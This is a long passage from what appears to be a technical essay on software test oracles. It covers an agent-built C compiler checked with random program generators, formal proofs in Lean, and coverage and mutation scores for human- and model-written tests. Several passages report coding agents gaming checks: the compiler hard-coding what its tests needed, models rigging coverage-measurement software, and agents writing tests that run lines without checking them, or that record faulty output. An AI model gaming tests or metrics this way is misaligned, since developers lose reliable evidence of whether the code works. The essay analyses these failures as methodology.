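In early 2026 a large AI-written program was tested with both a fixed suite and several of these generators. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. They produced about 100,000 lines in two weeks without internet access, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. In an endless loop, each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work and merged its changes with the others'. A human wrote one paragraph of the documentation and none of the code, according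 to Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's public repository.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent with a flawed verifier will solve the wrong problem. The compiler passes 99% of the GCC torture tests, a fixed collection of deliberately awkward C programs. It can build the database SQLite, the game Doom and a bootable version of the Linux kernel. On ordinary PCs, however, GCC has to compile one early stage of the kernel because the new compiler's output is too large.

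The kernel also required a new oracle. While the agents worked through a test suite, each could pick a different failing test. Compiling the kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini therefore compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and only the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the cause had to be in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agent narrowed the search by recompiling some of those with GCC. Each agent could then work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

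GCC's version of each file served as the known-good one, so nobody had to know what the correct machine code looked like. But the test checked only whether the kernel worked, and a kernel can work while containing miscompiled code that the trial run never executes.

Csmith and YARPGen, a newer generator from Regehr's research group, soon found such code. An issue on the project's GitHub page reported that the compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) then set up a repair loop:

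1. YARPGen generated programs until the compiler got one wrong.
2. A reduction tool cut the program down to a few lines that still triggered the fault, much as a property-based tester shrinks a bill.
3. Codex received the short program, with GCC and LLVM as references, and had to fix the compiler and add a regression test.

After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs ran overnight without a miscompilation. Regehr then switched to Csmith, which had not been used in the repairs, and another 200,000 or so programs passed.

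Most of the 11 bugs concerned the difference between signed and unsigned integers. In C, minus 8 converted to an unsigned 32-bit number becomes 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as an ordinary negative number. Regehr calls these surface-level mistakes, the kind that people make when they write a compiler without reading the standard closely. He doesn't recall ever finding one like them in GCC. Codex needed no guidance beyond the reduced programs and the reference compilers. It went badly wrong once, when a poorly reduced program contained undefined behaviour and so had no correct result.

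In an essay on executable oracles published later the same month, Regehr puts the number of miscompilation bugs at 34. Regehr doesn't break this figure down or explain how it relates to the earlier 11, which are the bugs with published fixes. It also differs from the count in the GitHub issue, which lists 19 miscompiled programs, several of which may share a cause. Regehr argues that the compiler would not have had these bugs if its agents had been able to run Csmith and YARPGen while they worked. This is plausible, at least for the kinds of program that the two tools generate, because Codex removed the 11 easily.

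Chris Lattner, who has spent much of his career building compilers, including Clang, reviewed the code itself. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the project real progress and compares it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early on. He sees nothing new in the design, which follows decades of established practice. He is more critical of choices that seem aimed at passing tests. He notes that the compiler hard-coded what its tests needed from the system's header files, apparently because it could not parse those files, which are messier than ordinary code. He concludes that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

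Regehr's result seems to count against this, but both can be right because random arithmetic barely tests header files. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the design was too specialised to repair, yet 11 fixes were enough for hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar programs. The generators also missed a class of faults. The Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) found that the compiler accepts many invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole records or declare the same variable twice. Csmith and YARPGen can't expose these faults because they write only valid programs, but a freely available, fixed collection of tests for the C standard's constraints can.

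### What 200,000 clean runs are worth

A clean run of random tests supports a claim that a fixed suite cannot. Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of all the inputs that a generator might produce. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

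*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if *n* random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Software with a higher rate would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time. For 200,000 programs, the bound is 1.5 in 100,000. The failure rate on Csmith programs was about 14% before the repairs, so it fell by a factor of several thousand.

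The rule of three closely approximates the exact formula, ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* to work out how many tests they need. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 tests by the exact formula and 300 by the rule of three.

The bound applies only to inputs like those the generator produces. Suppose a developer wants the expected result for free and generates bills backwards, by choosing a random share and multiplying it by the number of people:

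```
share, n = randint(0, 10000), randint(2, 10)
assert split_bill(share * n, n) == [share] * n
```

Every total now divides evenly. A million clean runs would correctly show that the function fails on fewer than 3 in a million such bills, even though it still loses money on 79% of the random bills in the earlier test. Likewise, the 2011 version of Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers or recursive functions, so a compiler that got every floating-point calculation wrong could still have passed 200,000 Csmith programs.

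The derivation also assumes that the oracle detects every failure and that the program stays the same. If an agent fixes a bug partway through testing, the count restarts at zero, so Regehr's bound is based only on the overnight runs after the last fix.

Fixed suites such as the torture tests give no such bound. The tests are not a random sample of the C programs people write, so a 99% pass rate doesn't estimate how often the compiler works. The agents also kept changing the compiler until it passed these tests, which would make even a random sample unreliable. A generator avoids this problem because it can always produce new programs.

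### Why fuzzers stop finding bugs

A test generator stops finding bugs in a program long before the program is free of them. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) call this the *saturation point* in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*. Some of the remaining bugs are too rare. If one generated program in ten million triggers a bug, running 200,000 of them gives only a 2% chance of finding it. For other bugs, the generator can't produce a program that triggers them, however long it runs.

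Program generators differ in which bugs they miss. After Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found large numbers in both, and YARPGen then found 83 more in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler. YARPGen systematically varies the style of the programs it writes, to delay the point at which it too stops finding new bugs. Its first version could not generate loops, so Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2023), in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers*, rewrote it to do so and found a further 122 bugs. The repaired version of Claude's compiler passes the tests from both tools, but this history makes that result somewhat less reassuring.

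Writing a new generator used to take a research group years, but language models have made it much faster. The compression library zlib was already being fuzzed continuously, with random inputs to its file functions, when Trail of Bits had GPT-5.5-Cyber build new test programs for it in a day. The most successful one created valid states that arise only when the operating system can't take data as fast as zlib writes it, and it found bugs there. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* describes how a developer working with Codex and Claude took three days to find 40 programs that ptxas, Nvidia's assembler for graphics chips, miscompiles. Several of the 40 may share a cause.

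Saturation also applies only to the current version of the code. RISE, an industry project for the RISC-V chip architecture, runs Csmith and YARPGen on GCC continuously and still finds bugs that GCC's own test suite misses, partly because GCC's developers keep adding code. A team whose agents change a program every day has even more reason to keep running its generators.

### When there is no reference

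Most new software has no trusted older version to compare it with. A developer can still ask a model for the same program several times and use the versions as pseudo-oracles for one another.

Valentin and colleagues turn this into a measurement. They define a model's *error* on a task, *E*, as the probability that a program it writes gives the wrong output on a random input. *Incoherence*, *I*, is the probability that two separately generated programs give different outputs on the same random input. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. Each is wrong with probability *E*, so

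*I* ≤ 2*E*

The error is therefore at least half the incoherence, and a developer can measure incoherence without knowing a single correct answer.

The researchers tried this with 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval. They generated ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 inputs. Disagreement between the programs exposed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, with no false alarms. Ranking the models by disagreement gave almost the same order as comparing their programs with reference solutions. Adding programs helped more than adding inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72%, and fifty exposed 81%. With ten programs per task, using a hundred times as many inputs raised the rate only from 68% to 74%.

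The guarantee against false alarms holds only if each input has one correct output, so a developer comparing bill-splitting programs would again have to sort the shares first.

Agreement between programs is much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error. On the MBPP tasks where all ten programs agreed, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. In the bill-splitter example, suppose again that nine of ten versions round down and one is correct. Two random picks are different versions 18% of the time, and the incoherence is 79% of that, or about 14%. This proves only that the error is at least 7%, when the actual error is about 71%. A majority vote would choose the faulty version. If all ten round down, they agree perfectly and the method finds nothing.

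Engineers met this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. This works well if the teams make unrelated mistakes. Two independent versions that each fail on 1% of inputs would fail together on 0.01%. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a substantial number of correlated errors among separately written versions, so a team that assumes independence will greatly underestimate how often versions fail together.

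Yang and colleagues cite that experiment as a possible objection to Csmith, which depends on compilers not sharing bugs. They had never seen two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs arise while the compiler works on its internal form of the program, and that these forms differ greatly between compilers. Ten programs from one model, by contrast, come from the same training and are likely to misread an unclear task in the same way, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between GCC and LLVM. The models in Valentin and colleagues' experiment date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on such problems, but we can't infer from this how many of the remaining mistakes they share.

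### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input at once. Take the correct bill-splitter, which computes a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* such that total = *nq* + *r*. It returns *r* shares of *q* + 1 and *n* − *r* shares of *q*, so the sum is

*r*(*q* + 1) + (*n* − *r*)*q* = *nq* + *r* = total

This holds for every bill and every positive number of people. The same proof fails for the faulty function, whose shares add up to *nq*, because it would require *r* to always be zero. A *proof assistant* such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, verifies each step of a proof mechanically. The checker is the oracle, and the theorem defines the expected behaviour.

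Anything the theorem omits remains unchecked. The specification does not require equal shares, so the function that charges one person the whole bill also satisfies it and has an equally valid proof. Somebody has to notice the missing requirement.

De Moura (2026) observed in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that nobody was then formally verifying Claude's C Compiler. AI has since produced substantial verified programs. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) presents lean-zip, a version of zlib that a general-purpose model translated into Lean and proved correct. Its main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, returns the original. Testers often check this round-trip property on random files, whereas the proof covers every file within the size limit.

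The theorem alone would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged. lean-zip's other proofs narrow this gap by covering parts of the compression format. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, but decompression programs have to handle damaged and malicious files too.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a fuzzer supplied such files. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that the agent running the tests would not know the code was verified and give up early. The agent, a Claude model, then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours with several memory checkers. More than 105 million executions turned up no memory faults in the verified code, and the agent called it one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

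They did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. It used the file size stated in an archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that every proof about a Lean program assumes works. When a program asked for an enormous block of memory, the size calculation could wrap around to a small number, and the program would then write far past the end of the block.

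CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof, had a similar record fifteen years earlier. Yang and colleagues found six miscompilations in its unverified front end. They found two more bugs because the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which the proof relied on, omitted a limit on the size of a number. They found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages after about six years of CPU time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimisation stages.

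Proof checkers can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made it accept a bogus, few-line proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

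## Coverage and mutation scores as measures of the tests

A developer whose tests all pass still has to decide whether the tests are thorough enough. Coverage and mutation scores measure thoroughness, but tests can score very high on both even when the program is faulty.

### Three ratios

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. An `if` has two outcomes, true and false, so full branch coverage requires tests that produce both.

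statement coverage = statements the tests run / all executable statements

branch coverage = decision outcomes the tests produce / all decision outcomes

A test suite can run every statement and still miss a branch. If an `if` has no `else`, one test in which the condition is true runs every line but leaves the false case untested. *Modified condition coverage* is stricter still and requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision that combines *n* yes-or-no conditions, one for each combination. The American aviation standard DO-178B requires a similar measure for the most critical aircraft software.

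None of these measures requires a test to check anything. A test that calls a function and ignores the result raises coverage as much as one that checks the whole result. Increment's *Testing beyond coverage* (2021) gives an example from Apache Commons Collections, a widely used Java library. The library's suite has 925 tests that run part of the `ensureCapacity` method, and none of them fails when someone alters the method.

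Mutation testing checks for this weakness. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement, and runs the tests on the altered version, called a *mutant*. The tests *kill* the mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise it *survives*.

mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants generated − equivalent mutants)

An *equivalent mutant* behaves like the original program, so no test can kill it. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is 10 or more behaves the same way. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person has to inspect the surviving mutants. Large studies often avoid this work by treating every mutant that survives the full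 suite as equivalent.

A test can kill a mutant only if it runs the altered line. Coverage measures only this first step from fault to detection, while killing a mutant requires every step, including the oracle's check.

### The missing cent at full coverage

Take the bill-splitting function and a single test:

```
assert split_bill(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]
```

The function's body is one statement, and the test runs it, so statement coverage is 100%. The body contains no decisions, so coverage tools also report 100% branch coverage. But the function still loses a cent when three people split 100 cents.

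This is a *fault of omission*, because the function lacks the step that hands out the remainder. Coverage measures the share of existing statements that ran, so a missing statement doesn't affect it. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives another example. A function can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success, but its caller checks only for the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one with a fatal error and one with success, reach 100% coverage. A third test, with a recoverable error, exposes the bug but looks redundant because it adds nothing to coverage.

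Omissions can also begin before anyone writes code. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) separates omissions in the code from those in the design and the requirements. If the company never said what should happen to the odd cent, that information is unavailable to the agent that wrote the function, the person who tests it and the coverage tool.

Mutation testing reveals somewhat more about the bill-splitter's test. A common kind of mutation replaces an arithmetic operation with one of its operands or with a different operation. The function has two operations, the division and the multiplication that repeats the share *n* times. Each has seven such mutants if the tool uses Python's six basic arithmetic operators. The test kills 13 of the 14, for a score of 93%. One of the killed mutants replaces the division with a multiplication, which makes every share 400.

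The surviving mutant replaces whole-number division, `//`, with ordinary division, `/`. It returns four shares of 25.0, and Python treats 25.0 as equal to 25, so the test passes. To kill this mutant, a tester needs a total that does not divide evenly, such as 100 cents for 3 people, and must write down the correct shares. Any list of whole cents that adds up to 100, such as 34, 33, 33, differs from what the original function returns, so the new test fails on the original program and exposes the fault.

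The mutant only pointed to an input that the tests had left out. It did not contain the missing step, and the tester had to supply the right answer. A tester who instead copied the function's current output, 33, 33, 33, into the test as the expected result would kill the last mutant and reach a perfect mutation score, but the test would then require the faulty output.

### The dispute over human-written tests

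Researchers have disagreed for years about whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. Two papers at the same conference in 2014 seemed to contradict each other. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, compared suites across 250 open-source Java projects and found that statement coverage strongly predicted how many mutants a suite killed, and did so better than branch or path coverage.

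Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites within a project instead. They took five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, and drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests: 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. They then calculated the rank correlation between coverage and mutants killed, which is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always kills more and 0 if there is no relationship. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95 when they ignored suite size, but fell when they compared only suites of equal size. For the date library Joda Time it dropped from at least 0.80 to almost 0, while for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it remained between 0.46 and 0.85.

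They explained that larger suites both cover more code and kill more mutants, so people often attribute to coverage an effect that comes from the number of tests. They advised developers to use coverage to find under-tested code but not to set it as a target, and thought that the mutation score might be a better measure of quality. Four years later, Papadakis and colleagues found that the link between a suite's mutation score and the real faults it found also became weak once they fixed the size of the suite.

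In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve these contradictions. The team included Holmes and Gopinath, who had been on opposite sides of the 2014 disagreement. They argue that fixing the size of a suite is a mistake, because developers write tests to exercise the program rather than to reach a set number, and a more thorough job usually takes more tests. Size and coverage therefore rise together, and holding either constant weakens the apparent effect of the other, whichever one actually causes better fault detection.

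Their statistical objection concerns studies that ask only whether a suite catches one particular fault. The correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score cannot reach 1. For a normally distributed score, the maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. For one fault in their data, 23 of 6,068 tests detect it. A suite made of a random tenth of those tests catches the fault 91% of the time, so even a perfect measure of quality would show a correlation of only about 0.56. For many faults in the 2018 study, the split between suites that caught the fault and suites that missed it was even more uneven, which made mutation scores look weaker than they were. This objection does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used the share of mutants killed rather than a yes-or-no result.

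Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults from open-source Java projects. They built some suites by picking tests at random and keeping each one that increased coverage, and others by keeping each one that increased the number of mutants killed. Both kinds of suite found more faults than random suites of equal size. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants until it reached its maximum, after which only mutants were useful for choosing more tests. Using coverage first and then switching to mutants was the best method at every stage.

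This is good evidence that coverage is useful for choosing tests. It does not refute the practical advice of Inozemtseva and Holmes, because tests chosen by a coverage criterion can find more faults than randomly chosen tests and still miss many at 100% coverage.

### Mutants without a score at Google

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Google that more than 24,000 developers have used. When a developer sends a change for review, the system measures coverage, makes at most one mutant for each changed line that the tests run, and shows the developer and the reviewer a few of the mutants that the tests fail to detect. It never calculates a mutation score, because doing so for two billion lines of code would take too much computing power and developers could not tell from a percentage which test to write.

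At first, developers judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be *unproductive*, meaning that the mutant was equivalent to the original or that a test for it would not improve the suite. One such mutant changes the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16. A test could detect this, but it would fail whenever someone adjusted the capacity for a good reason. Over six years, the team used developers' complaints to write more than a hundred rules that suppress such mutants, which raised the productive share from 15% to 89%.

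A companion paper, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), analysed almost 15 million mutants to study the effect on testing. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they changed when they edited it again, and the fewer new mutants survived. Testing did not increase in this way for files where developers saw only coverage results. Projects chose whether to use mutation testing, so part of the difference may come from the kind of team that opted in. The researchers did rule out several other explanations, including the size of the changes.

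They also examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed, all in code that the existing tests covered. For 1,043 of the bugs (69%), mutation testing of the faulty version would have produced a mutant that survives the existing tests but is killed by the test later written for the fix. A developer who had seen that mutant might have written the test earlier and found the bug. They did not measure whether this would happen, and the developer would also have needed to work out the right expected result.

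The researchers inspected 50 bugs from the other 31% and found 23 for which no obvious kind of mutation exists, including subtle configuration changes and mistakes in a higher-level specification. They conclude that mutation testing can help assess whether developers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the correct algorithm.

### When models write the tests

People wrote most of the tests in these studies. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis with tests written by 11 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4. They took 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug, gave each model either the buggy or the fixed version, and collected 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting the bug if one of its tests passed on the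 fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

When the models had seen the fixed version, those whose suites had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was equally strong for the mutation score. The sample was small, with 13 data points that included some models run both with and without extended reasoning, but the pattern mostly held when the researchers fixed the number of tests. Among suites from the same model, however, the correlations were weak. A team could therefore use these scores to choose which model should write its tests, but they would be little help in choosing between suites from that model.

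When the models were shown the buggy version, coverage no longer predicted bug detection, even across models. Models often treat the code they are shown as the specification, so their tests can run the faulty line and assert the faulty result. Mutation scores don't help here, because mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the original program. A developer would have to remove any test that exposes the existing bug before calculating the score.

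High coverage has some value when the code is correct and the tests are meant to catch errors introduced by later changes, but it is much less informative when an agent has just written the code and nobody knows whether it works.

### The hardest faults in AI-written code

Zhao and colleagues used bugs in human-written programs. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied cases where models write both the program and the tests. They used five models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) and four collections of Python tasks (HumanEval+, MBPP, BigCodeBench and NaturalCodeBench).

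Each model wrote ten programs from the original description of each task and ten from a deliberately defective description, which might be ambiguous or incomplete, for a total of 233,300 programs. The researchers ran these programs and the reference implementations on the benchmarks' own tests and on extra tests that a model had designed to reveal differences. They counted a program as faulty if its output differed from the reference on any test, and found 73,785 faulty programs (32%). This rate does not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because half the programs were written from defective descriptions.

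They then selected the faults that are hardest to trigger. They define the difficulty of a fault *f* for a set of tests *T* as

difficulty(*f*, *T*) = 1 − (tests in *T* that trigger *f* / all tests in *T*)

A fault that every test triggers has difficulty 0. The median for the faulty programs was 0.66, so about one test in three triggered a typical fault. If tests were independent, ten of them would trigger such a fault 98% of the time. The researchers discarded every fault with a difficulty below 0.75, which removed 43,272 of the 73,785. From the remaining 30,513, they kept only the hardest fault for each task and model, leaving 6,066, or 8% of the original number. The missing-cent fault would have been discarded if the tests were random bills like those in the previous section, because such bills trigger it 79% of the time, which gives it a difficulty of 0.21.

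A model then wrote a new pool of tests without being told to maximise coverage. For each fault, the researchers drew tests from the pool at random and kept each one that increased statement coverage, until the suite covered as much as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times, and did the same for branch coverage and mutants killed. Each suite therefore reached the highest score the pool allowed, which was not always 100%.

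A test suite triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the reference on at least one test. It detects the fault only if the output also contradicts the expected result in such a test.

| Suites selected for | Faults triggered | Faults detected | Triggered, all faults weighted equally | Detected, all faults weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% | 37% | 1.0% |
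| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% | 40% | 1.6% |

The first two columns average the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so the 91 faults from NaturalCodeBench count as much as the 3,925 from BigCodeBench. The last two give every fault equal weight. Branch coverage triggers the most faults under both weightings. Mutation testing leads only in detection, and only when faults have equal weight, although the paper's abstract reports a marginal advantage for it in both triggering and detecting faults. The differences between the criteria are small and change from one benchmark to the next.

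The gap between triggering and detecting faults is much larger. The tests detected only about one in twenty of the faults they triggered. For GPT-5-mini's programs on BigCodeBench, the suites triggered between 77% and 81% of the faults and detected at most 1%. More coverage would not have helped with the faults that were triggered but missed, because the tests either expected a wrong result or did not check the part that was wrong.

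Hamidi and colleagues tried to correct the expected results in tests that had triggered a fault. They kept the inputs, hid the faulty program, and asked a model to work out the right answers from the task description alone. In the suites selected for mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, to between 8% and 9%. In the best case, GPT-5-mini's programs on BigCodeBench, it rose from 1% to 28.6%. Hiding the code helped, but the tests still missed most of the triggered faults.

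This experiment is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the researchers knew which tests triggered a fault because they had a reference implementation, and a developer of new software would not have one. Second, detection did not change for the suites selected for statement or branch coverage. The researchers expected this because changing a test's expected results does not change its inputs, but that explains only why coverage stays the same. Better expected results should raise detection in any suite that already triggers the fault.

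The detection rates of 1% to 2% are low partly because of how the researchers chose the faults. They removed the easy majority and kept one fault per task and model because few tests trigger it, so the rates don't apply to AI-written faults in general. A model also wrote the tests, and human testers might have written better expected results. All the programs were short Python functions or scripts, mostly written by small or older models.

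The same selection weakens two of the paper's broader conclusions. Choosing tests by any of the three criteria was little better than choosing the same number at random, whereas Chen and colleagues found a clear advantage. This may be partly because a few tests are enough to cover a short function, after which coverage cannot distinguish between the remaining tests. Hamidi and colleagues also suggest that models make different kinds of mistakes from people, since artificial mutants often resemble human faults but did not lead to tests that caught the models' faults. They would need a comparison with equally hard human faults to establish this. These objections affect the gap between triggering and detecting less, because each suite's oracle had a chance to report every fault the suite triggered.

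### What coverage reveals about an agent's code

Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage. If no test has run a line, the tests cannot have detected a fault in it. *Flaws in coverage measurement*, a post on a Python developer's blog, recommends statement coverage as a good measure of what a suite leaves untested. It also warns that no tool can determine whether tests check the important things about a result.

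Unexecuted lines are especially informative in AI-written code. Besides leaving dead code behind, agents love to write what Regehr calls "weirdly excessive defensive code", which guards against situations that cannot arise. A more cautious agent might have written the bill-splitter like this:

```
def split_bill(total, n):
    if not isinstance(total, int):
        return []
    if n <= 0:
        return []
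    return [total // n] * n
```

The test with 100 cents and 4 people now runs three of the five statements in the function and produces two of the four decision outcomes, so statement coverage is 60% and branch coverage is 50%. The coverage report marks both `return []` lines as never executed. A reviewer can then ask whether a caller could pass zero people or a total that is not a whole number. If no caller could pass one of these inputs, the check for it is unnecessary and the agent should delete it. If a caller could, returning an empty list is probably wrong, because the whole bill disappears without an error message.

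A file with high coverage and a low mutation score contains code that the tests run but hardly check. This is sometimes harmless, for example when the code only writes log messages, but if the code calculates payments, the file is a good place to look for missing assertions.

### Why a coverage target spoils the measure

Suppose the developer sees the 60% and tells the agent to raise it. The agent can do so with two more tests:

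```
assert split_bill("100", 4) == []
assert split_bill(100, 0) == []
```

Statement and branch coverage are now both 100%, but the function still loses the cent because neither test gives it a bill that divides unevenly. In some ways this is worse than before. The coverage report no longer marks the two questionable lines, and the tests now pass only if the function returns an empty list, so both will fail if a developer later replaces that list with a proper error message.

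Coverage is informative when it rises as a side effect of testing what the program should do, because an unexecuted line then suggests that nobody considered that case. When coverage itself is the goal, an agent can write tests that execute a line without considering what it should do, and the percentage no longer distinguishes careful tests from careless ones. Human developers under pressure to meet a target can do the same, but an agent can produce hundreds of such tests in minutes.

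Regehr calls asking a model to improve coverage "an absolutely classic example" of how to misuse the metric. He has also seen models rig the software that measures coverage, which is more serious because even the record of which lines ran is then unreliable. A team can reduce this risk by measuring coverage outside the agent's workspace, with settings the agent cannot edit, but the agent's tests may still check nothing useful.

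Some tools use coverage to filter generated tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes Meta's TestGen-LLM, which keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. Most candidates fail at least one of these conditions. This is a sensible way to discard redundant tests when protecting code that already works, but for new code it can also discard tests that reveal bugs, which is a serious drawback. For example, a test that correctly expects 34, 33, 33 would fail on the faulty bill-splitter, so the filter would discard it. Even if the function were correct, the filter would reject this test if an earlier one had already covered the function's only line.

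Mutation scores are harder to inflate with empty tests than coverage is, because a test has to fail when the program is changed. But an agent can still meet a mutation target by recording whatever the program currently returns, as in the 33, 33, 33 example. At Google, developers can reject a mutant as not useful, and reviewers often object to a test that only confirms what the code currently does. An agent told to kill every mutant can't reject any of them. It is safer to give the agent the specification and one surviving mutant at a time, and to ask what the program should do on an input for which the original and the mutant behave differently.

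## When the model writes the tests or is rewarded for passing them

A test is evidence of whether a program is correct only if its expected result comes from somewhere other than the program, because otherwise the test compares the program with itself. Teams that use coding agents can lose this independence if a model derives the tests from the code or an agent fits the code to tests it can see.

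### Tests that record what the code does

Suppose the company shows a model the bill-splitting function, without the specification, and asks for tests. The model works out what the function returns for 100 cents and 3 people, and writes:

```
assert split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]
```

This test triggers the fault, which the three hand-written tests never did. It still passes because its expected result is the faulty output. When a developer repairs the function, the test fails, and the developer has to find out whether the repair or the test is wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls tests like this, which pass on faulty code and fail once somebody fixes the fault, *fault-enforcing tests*.

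Older test generators such as EvoSuite are designed to run the program and record its outputs as the expected results. This helps detect later changes if the program was right to begin with. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tried four language models on code from 24 Java projects and found that the models' expected results mostly matched what the code did, not what its developers intended. Language models can also read names and comments that hint at what the code is for, and these models did up to 15.4% better when the tests used developers' own names instead of EvoSuite's automatic ones.

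Models don't always base their tests on the code they are given. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) generated tests for 22,374 variants of existing programs. When a change altered what a program did, many tests still expected the original behaviour. Such a test would reveal an accidental change but raise a false alarm about a deliberate one.

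### Enforced faults in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests enforce faults in large projects. They took 145 pull requests that developers had merged into three Python libraries: 50 from SciPy (scientific computing), 50 from Qiskit (quantum computing) and 45 from pandas (data analysis). They introduced 60,780 artificial faults, each a small change to the code around these pull requests. They discarded every fault that the project's own tests caught, assuming that nobody would have merged it. They also discarded faults for which Claude Haiku 4.5, shown the original and faulty code, could not write a test that told them apart within eight attempts.

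The same model then acted as a developer's test generator. It saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the difference between the two, but never the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines, ran it, and revised it for up to six turns until it passed and covered those lines. The researchers ran the results on both the faulty and the correct code and sorted them into four classes:

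| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | Example for the bill-splitter | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | `sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100` | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | `split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]` | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | `split_bill(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]` | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
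| Invalid | Fails | Fails | `split_bill(100, 3) == [50, 50]` | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

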